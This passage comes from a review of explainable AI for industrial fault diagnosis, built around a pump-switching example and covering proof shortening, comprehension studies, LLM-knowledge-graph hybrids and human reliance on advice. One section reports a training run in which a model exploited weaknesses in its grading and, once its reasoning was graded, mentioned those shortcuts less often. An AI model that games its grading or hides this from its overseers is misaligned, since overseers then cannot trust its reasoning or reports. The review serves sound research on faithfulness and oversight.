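Another method is to merge neighbouring steps. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) presents Evee, a set of proof tools that can merge two steps if the combined step has no more premises than the later one had. In the pump tree, this would remove "P-101 may stop" and "P-102 is available", leaving eight statements, including all five facts. Removing "P-102 is available" is an improvement, because the recommendation would then rest directly on "P-102 has no recorded fault".

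A third method hides what the reader is likely to know. In *Evonne*, Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2022) describe a proof viewer that accepts a list of familiar terms and omits the proof of any statement that uses only those terms. They tested it on 2,000 proofs from a large medical ontology, each with at least five terms from the chosen list. The viewer shortened 770 of them, reducing 91 to a single statement. The other 679 shortened proofs kept 68% to 93% of their length on average, depending on the list.

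This method could do harm in the pump tree. If "P-102" and "available" were on the list, the viewer would display "P-102 is available" without A1 beneath it. That would save one line but hide the fact that most needs checking, since a user can understand the statement without knowing whether it is true.

The amount of detail can also depend on the reader. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, gave each concept a complexity rating and asked users to rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. By default, their program shows concepts rated between the user's level and two points above it, and links the concepts on either side of any it omits. It always keeps the first and last concepts in a chain. A user at level 3 reads that overactive parathyroid glands raise the calcium in the blood, which causes kidney stones. On request, the program adds the intermediate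 steps of bone breakdown and extra calcium in the urine. A separate importance rating keeps key concepts in the explanation whatever their complexity. Engineers could use such a rating to keep A1 from being omitted.

### "Why this and not that?"

People often ask for a comparison rather than a full derivation. MYCIN answered "why not" questions one rule at a time, so a user might have to ask several questions to find the reason.

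Wallis and Shortliffe describe a different approach in BLAH, a program that drew on studies of how people explain decisions to one another. BLAH presents the differences between alternatives before the similarities. For the question "Why run P-102 and not P-101?", an explanation in this order would start with the fact that P-101 has a hot, vibrating bearing and P-102 has no recorded fault. The fact that both pumps can cool E-4 would come later.

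Listing the differences first suits a busy operator, but an explanation that stopped there would leave out a similarity such as a shared oil tank, even if the knowledge base included it. For a standby machine, the explanation should state early what it shares with the failing one.

An operator might also ask, "Why switch pumps instead of reducing the load?" None of the rules R0 to R4 mentions reducing the load, so the faithful answer is that the software did not evaluate that option. The operator then knows that comparing the two options is left to them. The explanation should not claim that switching is safer, because the rules don't support that.

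### Preference and comprehension

In the 2022 Evee study, Alrabbaa and colleagues interviewed 10 people who often worked with the logics behind ontologies. In each of five tasks, participants generated two proofs of the same conclusion and said which was easier to understand. The "elimination" proofs remove one or more terms at each step and skip the small inferences involved. ELK is a reasoner, and Lethe and Fame are tools for removing terms.

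| Task | Proofs compared | Participants' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elimination proof and detailed proof, both from Lethe | 60% elimination, 10% detailed, 30% no difference |
| 2 | Elimination proofs from Fame and Lethe | 50% Fame, 30% Lethe, 20% no difference |
| 3 | ELK's proof and Fame's elimination proof, optimised for size | 70% found ELK's steps easier, 20% Fame's, 10% no difference |
| 4 | ELK's proof as normally displayed and optimised for size | All chose the optimised proof |
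| 5 | ELK's optimised proof and Lethe's detailed proof | All chose the detailed proof |

Each person accounts for 10 percentage points, so the result for the first task is six people against one. The tasks also show no general preference for long or short proofs. In the fifth task, more participants preferred the "detailed" proof because it was shorter and had simpler steps. When the interviewers asked whether a long proof with simple steps is easier than a short one with intricate steps, some participants agreed up to a point, while others valued the overview that a short proof gives.

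The study recorded what people found easier but did not test whether they had understood. Other studies have the same limit. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), 12 people read two explanations and said whether each made sense. For both, 75% answered with a plain yes, but a false explanation can also make sense to readers.

When researchers measure comprehension, the preferred format often makes no difference. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports four studies with between 16 and 173 participants each. Most people preferred short proofs drawn as trees, but this format had no effect on how well they understood the proofs. The studies also found no evidence that the format people understood best depended on their skill in logic. There was clearer evidence that the reader's ability mattered. In the study with 101 participants,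 scores on a general reasoning test explained 30% of the variation in how well people solved logic problems.

*STL* (2023) found a similar split for formal specifications, which state precisely how a system should behave. Participants tended to prefer text to formulas and trees, but their performance did not differ significantly across the three formats.

The first of the four studies of proof formats used medical examples, and some participants spotted an odd statement immediately, without looking at the proof. The researchers therefore switched to letters and meaningless words, such as "woals", in later studies. This tests logic more cleanly, but it removes the knowledge that an engineer would use to catch a false premise, as a mechanic could by objecting to a 90 °C limit. The studies therefore provide little evidence of how well engineers find errors in traces from their own plant.

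Interactive proofs have had better results. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) links written mathematical proofs to versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Readers can click on a statement to see what it depends on, or try the proof with a specific number. For example, one theorem states that x² − 1 is never prime if x is greater than 2. If the reader sets x to 2, which gives the prime number 3, the display marks the steps that fail. In a test with 16 people, those who used these features gave more correct and more detailed answers to comprehension questions than those who had the written proof and a chatbot. An instructor also preferred their descriptions of the proofs.

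The study is small, and it tested several features together, so its results may not be due to tracing dependencies. Kambhamettu and colleagues note that an earlier system, e-Proofs, also linked statements to their premises. Students liked it, but it did not measurably improve their comprehension. Its proofs were videos, and viewers could not try their own examples. The pump software could easily be extended to let engineers try their own values. An engineer could lower the bearing temperature to 89 °C, see R1 fail, and learn that the recommendation depends on a margin of six degrees.

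The measure closest to an engineer's task comes from *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), in which software derived requirements from regulations and explained them in plain language. The 25 participants were mostly software developers and requirements engineers. After seeing the explanations, their rate of identifying concerns, such as ambiguities and edge cases, rose from 40.0% to 59.2%. Some of the increase may come from looking at the same requirements a second time.

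### What a short explanation hides

Participants in the same study also said they had less need to consult the original regulation. This saves time when the explanation is right, but a reader who no longer opens the regulation is less likely to notice an error in the explanation.

The shortest explanation of the pump recommendation would be "Switch to P-102, because P-101 has a degraded bearing." An operator can read it in seconds, but it doesn't give the condition of P-102. The complete version has ten entries. If each had the six fields suggested earlier for R1, the operator would have 60 items to read in the middle of the night. Few people would read them all, so they could miss A1.

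Letting readers expand a short explanation is a reasonable compromise, but many operators will probably see only the default version because they have to ask for more. In MYCIN, users could type a number after WHY to set the level of detail, and the system would combine several rules into a summary. Wallis and Shortliffe report that people seldom used this feature and would have preferred the system to recognise when a summary was appropriate.

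Designers should therefore cut inference steps before they cut facts. A second program can check the steps, but somebody has to look at the plant to check the facts. Among the facts, those with no substitute should come first, in line with Adams and Levine's advice on where to take the most care. For the pumps, the default display could be:

> Switch to P-102. The bearing of P-101 is degraded (96 °C, 9.2 mm/s), and E-4 may lose cooling. P-102 has no recorded fault, but its last inspection was two years ago.

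This explanation includes three of the five facts and gives the operator a reason to look at P-102 before starting it. It leaves out F3 and F4, which come from the piping drawing. If the drawing is out of date and P-102 no longer serves E-4, the operator would have to open the full trace to see that the recommendation depends on the drawing.

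## Combining language models and learned predictors with encoded knowledge

A fixed template could produce the default display for the pump recommendation. A language model could answer the operator's follow-up questions, and a learned predictor might detect a failing bearing before its temperature reaches 90 °C. Either would add a step that R0 to R4 do not cover. Ferilli, Bernasconi and Redavid, in *The GraphBRAIN Knowledge Graph Framework for XAI through Multistrategy Reasoning*, warn that an explanation composed after the event may be sensible but wrong.

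Engineers combine these parts in five main ways, and each leaves a different step without a derivation:

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Step without a derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor with a rule check | Sensor data | A prediction, and whether it agrees with the rules | From the data to the prediction |
| Language model with retrieved facts | A question | An answer that cites facts from a knowledge graph | The choice of facts, and the step from them to the answer |
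| Language model as translator | A question in ordinary language | A reasoner's proof and answer | From the question to the logical query |
| Language model as narrator | A finished derivation | An explanation in ordinary language | From the derivation to the text |
| Language model alone | Sensor data or a question | An answer with written reasoning | Every step |

### Learned predictors checked against rules or physics

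Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino (2025), in *Nomological Deductive Reasoning for Trustworthy, Human-Readable, and Actionable AI Outputs*, checked a learned model against a set of rules for consumer credit. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified 300 loan applicants as good or bad risks, and a rule engine tested whether each classification followed from the rules. All 300 passed, but the reported accuracy was 97%, so about nine of the classifications that passed were wrong.

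The rules made this easy because they conflict. Rule L2 classifies a young applicant with a long loan as a high risk, but L5 rules out that classification for anyone whose loan runs for more than 12 months. The engine can therefore support either classification of a 22-year-old who wants a five-year loan.

Consistent rules would catch more errors, but designers still have to choose how strict the check should be. A strict check accepts only predictions that follow from the rules, which the rules could have produced without the predictor. A lenient check accepts any prediction that doesn't contradict the rules, so a wrong prediction passes whenever no rule covers the case. If a model flags P-101 at 85 °C because of a subtle vibration pattern, the strict check rejects the warning because R1 requires a temperature above 90 °C. The lenient check accepts the warning, but the trace contains no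 reason to believe it.

Physics can provide a check with more content. When the outer ring of a rolling bearing has a pit, every ball that passes strikes it, so the rate of impacts depends on the bearing's geometry and the speed of the shaft. Say the shaft of P-101 turns 25 times a second, and its bearing has nine balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle on which their centres travel. If the balls press straight outwards on the rings, the rates are:

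- pit in the outer ring: 9/2 × 25 × (1 − 0.2) = 90 impacts per second
- pit in the inner ring: 9/2 × 25 × (1 + 0.2) = 135 impacts per second

In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict both the bearing fault type and this frequency, with an average error of about 6 Hz. If the network classified the fault in P-101 as an outer-ring pit but predicted 133 Hz, an engineer would know something was wrong without opening the pump.

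Chen and colleagues tested how well the gap between the predicted and theoretical frequencies identifies wrong classifications. Given one wrong and one right classification, the wrong one had the larger gap 97% of the time on one public dataset and 87% on another. The classifier's own confidence score did better, at 98% and 97%. The frequency check is still useful because it also separated right from wrong among the classifications that the network was confident about. But the same trained network predicts both the fault and the frequency, so it could misread a signal and get both wrong in a way that matches.

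### Answers from retrieved facts

To answer general questions about the feedwater system, Marandi and colleagues had a language model write a query to fetch relevant facts from the knowledge graph, then compose an answer from those facts. In five runs of 20 such questions, the model wrote a correct query 96% of the time. Marandi and colleagues did not score the answers, so this figure does not measure how often the text went beyond the facts.

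A cited fact can be true and still fail to support the sentence it accompanies. Suppose an operator asks whether P-102 can take over from P-101, and the query returns two facts:

- P-102 – *standby for* – E-4
- P-102 – *recorded faults* – none

The model's answer is that P-102 is ready to run, and it cites both. An operator who looks them up will find them exactly as quoted, but neither is evidence that the pump will start.

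Retrieval can also miss the relevant fact. Suppose somebody has now entered the shared oil tank as T-7 and recorded its oil as contaminated. A query that fetches everything one link away from P-102 returns the link to T-7 as its oil source, but not the contamination, which is attached to the tank and so is a second link away. The model never receives that fact, and its answer would look as well supported as before.

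The meaning of a link also matters. *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems* (Li and Groth, 2026) compares graphs whose links stand for statistical similarity, physical connection, function or cause. Two pumps may be linked because their temperatures rise together on hot days, or because one feeds the other. A language model that treats the link as causal would be wrong in the first case, and citing the link alone would not reveal the mistake.

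A tester can check whether a cited fact influenced an answer by removing or changing the fact and asking again. If the model still answers that P-102 is ready after the tester changes its record to "failed start test", the record did not influence the answer. Language models can give different answers to identical prompts, so the tester also has to repeat the original question to see how often the answer varies when no facts have changed.

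### Translating a question into logic

A reasoner can give an engineer a proof only after something has turned the question into a logical query. Suppose an engineer asks, "Is a standby pump available for E-4?" By "available", the engineer means that the pump passed a start test this week. The language model finds R0 in the knowledge base and encodes the word accordingly:

- **Meant:** *x* is a standby pump for E-4, and *x* passed a start test in the last seven days.
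- **Encoded:** *x* is a standby pump for E-4, and *x* has no recorded fault.

The reasoner uses F4 and A1 to prove that P-102 satisfies the encoded query. Each step is valid and both premises are true. The engineer reads "Yes, P-102 is available" and orders the switch, although nobody has tested P-102 this week. A second program would also approve the proof because it contains no mistake, even though the encoded query differs from the engineer's question.

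Showing the engineer the query in words helps only if the words differ from the engineer's own. The engineer can spot the misunderstanding in "P-102 has no recorded fault" but not in "P-102 is available." Developers can also try the query on cases where the two meanings give different answers, such as a pump with a clean record and no recent test. The error would go unnoticed if every pump in their test set with a clean record had also passed a start test that week.

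People make translation errors as well. In the credit study, rule L9 is described in the text as "applicants under 25 have a higher risk of default", but the formula printed beneath it is the one for L8, that property owners are not a high risk. This may be just a printing mistake, but a reasoner given that formula would never apply the rule about age, and its derivations would still be valid.

Marandi and colleagues tested a form of translation with 40 other questions about the feedwater system. Half were about what a failed component would affect, and half were about which components a function needs. The language model had to choose a program for tracing the graph and give it inputs. It did both correctly for an average of 38.8 questions (97%) over five runs. If the pump software did as well, about 3% of its derivations would start from the wrong query. With ten premises that are each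 99% probable, this would lower the recommendation's minimum probability under Adams's bound from 90% to 87%.

Marandi and colleagues had trained the model further on examples of such questions, and they based the test on what experts typically ask. They acknowledge that the test may not cover ambiguous phrasing. This is a substantial limit, because an engineer would use an ordinary word like "available" without noticing that it is ambiguous.

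A model can also produce a formal program that does none of the reasoning. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes models trained to write in Prolog, a language that derives answers from facts and rules. When training rewarded only correct final answers, the models learned to reason in ordinary language and wrote only enough Prolog to state the result. In the pump example, such a program might contain only the fact "recommend P-102", which Prolog would then prove. When training rewarded the structure of the programs, the models kept their reasoning in Prolog, but their answers were less accurate.

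### Putting a finished derivation into words

A language model can omit relevant inputs when it describes a diagnosis made by another program, as GPT-4 did in the Argonne trial. PRO-AID gave GPT-4 its result and the sensors behind each residual. GPT-4 listed the five active residuals and their inputs, then combined the inputs into a single set of five sensors for the operator to examine, but it left out four of the inputs it had listed. Their labels suggest that they are "virtual sensors", values that PRO-AID calculates for unmeasured quantities. One of them, apparently a flow, is an input to all five residuals.

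GPT-4's answer also leaves out residual 4, which stayed inactive and is the best evidence against the faulty thermocouple. All five active residuals share three inputs, including that thermocouple, so an operator cannot tell from the list alone which of the three is at fault. Residuals 3, 5 and 6 are versions of the same heat-transfer equation, and each replaces a different temperature reading with a calculated value. Residual 4 is probably the version that replaces the faulty reading. If so, the equation balanced without that thermocouple, which an operator could easily understand and check.

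Dave and colleagues also had GPT-4 interpret sensor data directly. For a healthy thermocouple, it described the readings as "becoming less consistent over time" and then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was right, but part of the evidence it gave suggests a fault. Current models probably make fewer such errors than GPT-4 did in 2024, but Dave and colleagues did not score the wording, so the trial provides no error rate for comparison.

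Chen and colleagues measured how often a language model adds unsupported claims to maintenance reports. Their network first diagnoses the fault, then passes the model a fixed record of the fault type, the predicted frequency and the times of the impacts. The model writes the report from this record and cannot change the diagnosis. Even when the model had detailed instructions not to add anything, 10–12% of its reports contained a claim that the record did not support. Further training on examples of records and reports reduced this to 2%, and the researchers found no invented quantities in their sample. At that rate, a site that produces 50 reports a day would still average one report a day with an unsupported claim.

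Designers can remove this risk by not using a language model at this stage. *Moxia* (2026) describes a system that solves mathematical problems and generates explanations using a program with access only to the trace. The program can describe recorded steps but cannot add any. On the test problems, 4,770 of the 4,780 correct answers came with a derivation. For seven of the other ten, the system displayed a notice that no explanation was available.

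*Moxia* uses a language model only to extract the inputs. For one counting problem, the model extracted *n* = 7 and *k* = 3, and ordinary code did the calculation. If the model had extracted *k* = 4, the explanation would still have accurately described what the code did, but the code would have done the wrong calculation for the problem.

Templates would be enough for the standard pump display, since each rule needs only one or two sentences with blanks for the names and readings. The text would be stiff to read, and templates could not answer unexpected questions. A site could use templates to show the recommendation and its premises, and have a language model answer follow-up questions in a visibly separate part of the screen.

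### When the language model can overrule the diagnosis

In some systems, the language model makes the final decision. In *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025), the model receives a rule-based diagnosis, a confidence value and a panel of diagnostic plots. It evaluates whether the diagnosis is reasonable, then gives its own verdict with reasons. If it rejects the rule-based diagnosis, the derivation from the rules no longer explains the system's output.

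This arrangement can also lower accuracy. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven recent language models on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant with six possible classes of fault. A conventional statistical model, the specialist, made its own diagnosis of each run. The results were:

| Who diagnosed the fault | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models shown the specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% |
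| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Perfect choice between the specialist and the language model | 92.8% |

The specialist's advice helped the language models, but the plant would have done better to use the specialist alone. Most of the loss came from cases where the language model did not follow correct advice. In 295 of the 1,050 diagnoses, the specialist was right where the language model alone had been wrong, and the language model's final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where only the language model had been right, it switched to the specialist's wrong answer 15 times. Even with explicit instructions on how to weigh the two sources, the language models did worse than the specialist alone.

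Kim's specialist was a statistical model, and language models might respond differently to a rule-based diagnosis that comes with its derivation. The language models were also right in some cases where the specialist was wrong, as the last row of the table shows. Before letting a language model overrule R1, engineers should compare the combined system with R1 alone. If they want to use the language model's independent judgement, the display could report any disagreement to the operator and leave the rule-based diagnosis in place.

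### A clinical engine restricted to licensed claims

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes an engine that limits what an explanation can contain and which actions it can recommend. For each patient, the engine considers dengue, malaria and influenza. It recommends an action only when a recorded rule and a list of approved actions both permit it.

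One such action is the NS1 test, a blood test for dengue useful in the first week of illness. The engine can recommend it only if the patient's record lacks the relevant evidence and the policy lists the test for dengue. The trace then records both conditions, the rule's name, the conclusion and a reason. The engine cannot recommend a test that is not on the list.

The engine also distinguishes whether a finding is on record, whether that record is complete, and whether the finding points towards the disease. For example, one patient had a white blood cell count that did not point to dengue, but had no NS1 result. R0 does not make the similar distinction between inspected and uninspected pumps.

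Das and colleagues tested whether treating partial records and unhelpful findings as missing would change the engine's advice. They ran the original engine and a version altered in this way on 30 patients and three diseases, which gave 90 pairs of traces. The recommended actions differed in 20 pairs. In ten of these, all for dengue, the altered version treated a partial record of thickened blood, a warning sign, as no record, and recommended rest and fluids by mouth instead of urgent review. In the other ten, it added a test for dengue or influenza.

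The rest of the evaluation checked the software's records:

- **Stored results for 11,289 patients.** All 203,202 comparisons of numbers between different parts of the output matched. A check on whether two parts agreed that evidence was present failed in 12,117 of about 1.7 million rows, or 0.7%. All of these failures came from five recurring conflicts in labelling.
- **Complete runs for 30 patients.** Every run finished and passed the checks on its traces, sources and recommendations.
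- **Planted errors.** The researchers put a single fault into each of 450 copies of the traces, such as a false premise, an unknown rule or a source file that does not exist. A checking program found all 450 and accepted the 90 unaltered traces.

The study had no participants. It used public, anonymous patient records, and the researchers recruited no clinicians to read the explanations. The two clinical co-authors reviewed and corrected the policy on tests, supportive care and urgent review. Das and colleagues state that they have not established whether the advice is clinically correct or useful. They also leave explanations written by a language model to future work, so nobody has yet tested whether the engine can keep such explanations within the licensed claims.

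The word "proof" in the title needs some care because the rules are ordinary Python conditional statements, and several types of step record no more than eight findings. One rule also tests whether a finding points to the disease but leaves that test out of its recorded premises. The disease scores come from a separate system that sorts patients into two groups by statistical similarity, and the engine uses them unchanged. A clinician could therefore trace why the engine recommended an NS1 test, but would need other evidence to judge the scores.

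### Reasoning written by a language model alone

A language model can also diagnose a fault and write out its reasoning without any rules or reasoner. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) applies this design to a simulated petrol engine. The model returns the location and type of a fault with an explanation, and the paper argues that an engineer can then accept or reject the diagnosis on technical grounds. An engineer can judge whether the written argument is good, but a good argument may not be the one that produced the diagnosis.

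*OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical plants, requires its language model to choose from a catalogue of known faults, list the evidence for and against each candidate, and suggest checks that would help an operator tell them apart. The model therefore cannot invent a fault, but it can still choose the wrong one, which can affect which actions the system considers. The system validates its actions later. In one test configuration, it tried them on a copy of the simulated plant's true state, which operators of a real plant would not have.

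Researchers can check whether written reasoning is valid. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a program extracted about 89,000 simple statements from the reasoning behind 1,768 correct answers to logic problems. A theorem prover found that 94.6% of the statements followed from the facts of the problem. This is a good result, because training had rewarded only the final answers. However, an average answer contained about 50 statements, so two or three of them were unsupported.

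The prover cannot show that the model relied on the statements that do follow. *TRUE* (2026) uses a different test, in which a separate program has to recover the correct answer from the explanation without seeing the original problem. If the program succeeds, the explanation contains enough information to reach the answer, but the model may still have reached it another way. The pump diagnosis, for example, followed from a noise report written after the software made its recommendation, so the software could not have used it.

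Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence that written reasoning can become less informative during training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduce the company's approach to safety and security for the model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's account of a training run in which the grading covered the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, meaning it exploited a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

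Over the same run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not graded, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that grading the reasoning caused the change.

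This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so its percentages do not apply to language models in general. The same mechanism could still affect an engineering firm that trained a diagnostic model by marking down explanations its engineers disliked. The model might learn to write more acceptable explanations without changing how it diagnoses faults.

A better test changes the inputs. Suppose a language model diagnoses a degraded bearing in P-101 and cites the vibration of 9.2 mm/s. Testers could lower that figure to 2 mm/s and run the model again. They could also change something the explanation does not mention, such as a technician's note blaming the bearing. If the diagnosis depends on the note and not on the vibration, the explanation is unfaithful. Kim's experiments found such influence on all five diagnostic datasets, where a sentence giving a wrong outside diagnosis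 led language models to abandon some initially correct answers.

Engineering researchers rarely run such tests. Li and Groth write that explanation validity, which for them includes faithfulness and physical sense, is "still insufficiently evaluated" in work on fault diagnosis.

### Checking generated text against the derivation

When a language model puts a finished derivation into words, a program can compare the two. How much it catches depends on the kind of error. For the pump recommendation, the possibilities include:

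| Generated sentence | Derivation or plant | Can a program catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| "The bearing of P-101 is at 69 °C." | F1: 96 °C | Yes, by comparing numbers |
| "P-103 is the standby pump for E-4." | F4: P-102 | Yes, by comparing names |
| "P-101 will stop." | By R2, P-101 may stop | Only if it distinguishes "may" from "will" |
| "P-102 is ready to run." | A1: no recorded fault | Only if it compares meanings |
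| "Switch to P-102, because P-101 has a degraded bearing." | Both parts are correct, but A1 is missing | Only if somebody has marked A1 as required |
| "P-102 has no recorded fault." | A1 is the same, but nobody has inspected P-102 | No, because the text matches the derivation |

Comparing numbers and names is easy and reliable. It would have revealed that GPT-4's combined list of sensors at Argonne was shorter than the lists it came from, but it would have missed the contradiction about the healthy thermocouple because that contained no wrong number or name.

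Before it can compare meanings, the checker has to do another translation, from sentences into formal statements. The program in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* kept errors down by extracting only simple assertions and skipping hypothetical ones marked by words such as "might". A similar checker for the pumps could skip "P-101 may stop" and "E-4 may lose cooling", which make up most of the case for switching.

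*VeryTrace* (2026) combines fixed checks with audits by a language model. It converts written reasoning into explicit claims, tests them, and returns a report that locates the errors so that a model can repair them. This improved results on mathematics, planning and family-relationship problems. An auditing model can distinguish "ready to run" from the weaker claim "no recorded fault", but it can also make mistakes. Developers therefore need to measure its error rate on sentences like those in the table.

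Such a test should contain realistic mistakes. The 450 errors planted in the clinical study were all of five specified types, and the source check confirmed only that a file existed, not that it supported the statement. A perfect score on such errors is useful evidence that the checking program works as designed, but it does not show how likely the program is to catch a subtle change of wording.

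To catch omissions, a checker must also look for each required premise in the explanation. If it only checks whether each sentence has support, it will approve an explanation that leaves out A1. Someone has to decide in advance which premises are required, and for the pumps the list should include the date of P-102's last inspection. The software can then print those premises directly from the knowledge base beside the generated text, so the operator will see them whatever the language model writes.

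## How explanations change trust and reliance

An operator can read when pump P-102 was last inspected and still start it without going to look at it. Experiments that include wrong advice can show how much an explanation changes what people do.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

People can rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A customer can also trust an adviser in general but reject one suggestion.

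People's self-reported reliance on an AI system is only a rough guide to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425). Their questionnaire answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the recommendations (r² ≈ 0.18).

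Many experiments measure appropriate reliance by counting how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues point out a flaw in that count. An operator who has already decided to switch to P-102, and then reads the same recommendation, accepts right advice without relying on it. In their method, each person decides, sees the advice, and then decides again. They leave out every case in which the person and the system agreed from the start, and use two rates for the rest:

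- The switching rate applies when the person was wrong at first and the system was right. It is the share of these decisions in which the person changes to the system's answer.
- The holding rate applies when the person was right at first and the system was wrong. It is the share of these decisions in which the person keeps their own answer.

Researchers call these rates "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that ten took this approach.

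### More correct decisions at a higher cost

Suppose operators disagree with the pump software on 70 occasions. The software is right on 50 of them and the operators are right on 20. The site then adds a trace to each recommendation, and the same mix of cases comes up again:

| | Without the trace | With the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Operator switches to right advice (out of 50) | 30 (60%) | 40 (80%) |
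| Operator holds out against wrong advice (out of 20) | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) |
| Correct final decisions (out of 70) | 44 | 50 |
| Missed corrections | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 | 10 |

Accuracy rises from 63% to 71%, and a researcher who measured only accuracy would recommend the trace. But the two kinds of mistake may have very different consequences. After a missed correction, P-101 might run for another hour until a second alarm sounds. After accepting wrong advice, the operators might run P-102 on contaminated oil with E-4 at full load. If accepting wrong advice costs ten times as much as a missed correction, the totals are:

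- without the trace: 20 × 1 + 6 × 10 = 80
- with the trace: 10 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 110

The trace prevents ten missed corrections but leads users to accept wrong advice in four more cases. It therefore reduces total harm only if accepting wrong advice is less than 2.5 times as harmful as missing a correction.

The result also depends on how often the software is right. Both rates moved by 20 percentage points, so at a cost ratio of ten to one, the trace is a net benefit only if the software is right more than ten times as often as the operator when they disagree. Well-tested software might meet that condition, but in this example the software is right only 2.5 times as often.

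In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher switching rate than explanations based only on features (confidence interval 0.3–32.9%) and a lower holding rate than no explanation (confidence interval 1.0–24.6%). Both intervals are wide, so the direction of each effect is better established than its size.

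The two rates are based on how a decision turned out, which Fok and Weld (2023) object to in *In Search of Verifiability*. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure, the person is sensible to follow the system, even if it occasionally turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate if the person follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right. This standard is fairer to an operator who could not have known about a shared oil tank. Designers still need the outcome-based rates, because P-102 will be damaged whether or not the operator was to blame.

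### An early experiment with auditors

Researchers were testing how explanations affect professionals well before language models. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995), 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing expert system, with traces, rationales and strategies as explanations. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and rationales changed the auditors' attitudes the most.

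Ye and Johnson measured acceptance, not whether the auditors accepted the right conclusions. They expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. People in those fields may find it hardest to notice that a persuasive rationale is false. An operator may find the rationale for switching pumps more convincing than a list of readings, even though the shared oil tank makes that rationale false.

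### Accuracy and confidence

Later experiments compared people's decisions with known answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI system's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles each, asking them to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI system's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their answer after each. The explanation was either text from a language model or a heat map of the image.

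| | Alone | After the AI system's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate when they saw the system's answer, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation. The increase in confidence was small, but the accuracy figures didn't justify it. Participants knew that the system had been right about 76% of the time, yet their own accuracy stayed far below that. Participants who were more confident at the start were less likely to adopt an answer that conflicted with their own.

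Cohen and colleagues then gave ten puzzles each to 100 other people, in five groups of 20. The AI system was right on six of the ten, so anyone who copied all its answers would have scored 60%. The group without help got 24.6% right, and the four groups with help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among those four.

The group that saw a language model's explanations accepted 84.2% of the right answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. The group that saw the system's probability for each option accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The difference in corrections narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), so it may be due to chance. The researchers also applied a fixed rule to the probability group's responses. The rule used the system's answer when the most probable option was far enough ahead of the next, and the participant's answer otherwise.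 It scored 69.5%, which suggests that the participants and the system had complementary knowledge that the participants did not combine on their own.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used a more familiar task. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether 16 asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right on 12 of them. Explanations raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Because people followed the advice somewhat more often and most of it was right, their overall accuracy improved, but there was no evidence that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

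Weighing the two kinds of error gives a less favourable result here too. In 100 recommendations, 75 of them right, explanations would lead people to accept about 3.5 more right recommendations and 0.58 more wrong ones. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, explanations prevent 3.5 units of harm and add 5.8. However, the true change in acceptance of wrong advice could be zero, in which case explanations would be worthwhile however harmful wrong advice is. An experiment would need many more cases of wrong advice to settle this, and those cases matter most in safety-critical work.

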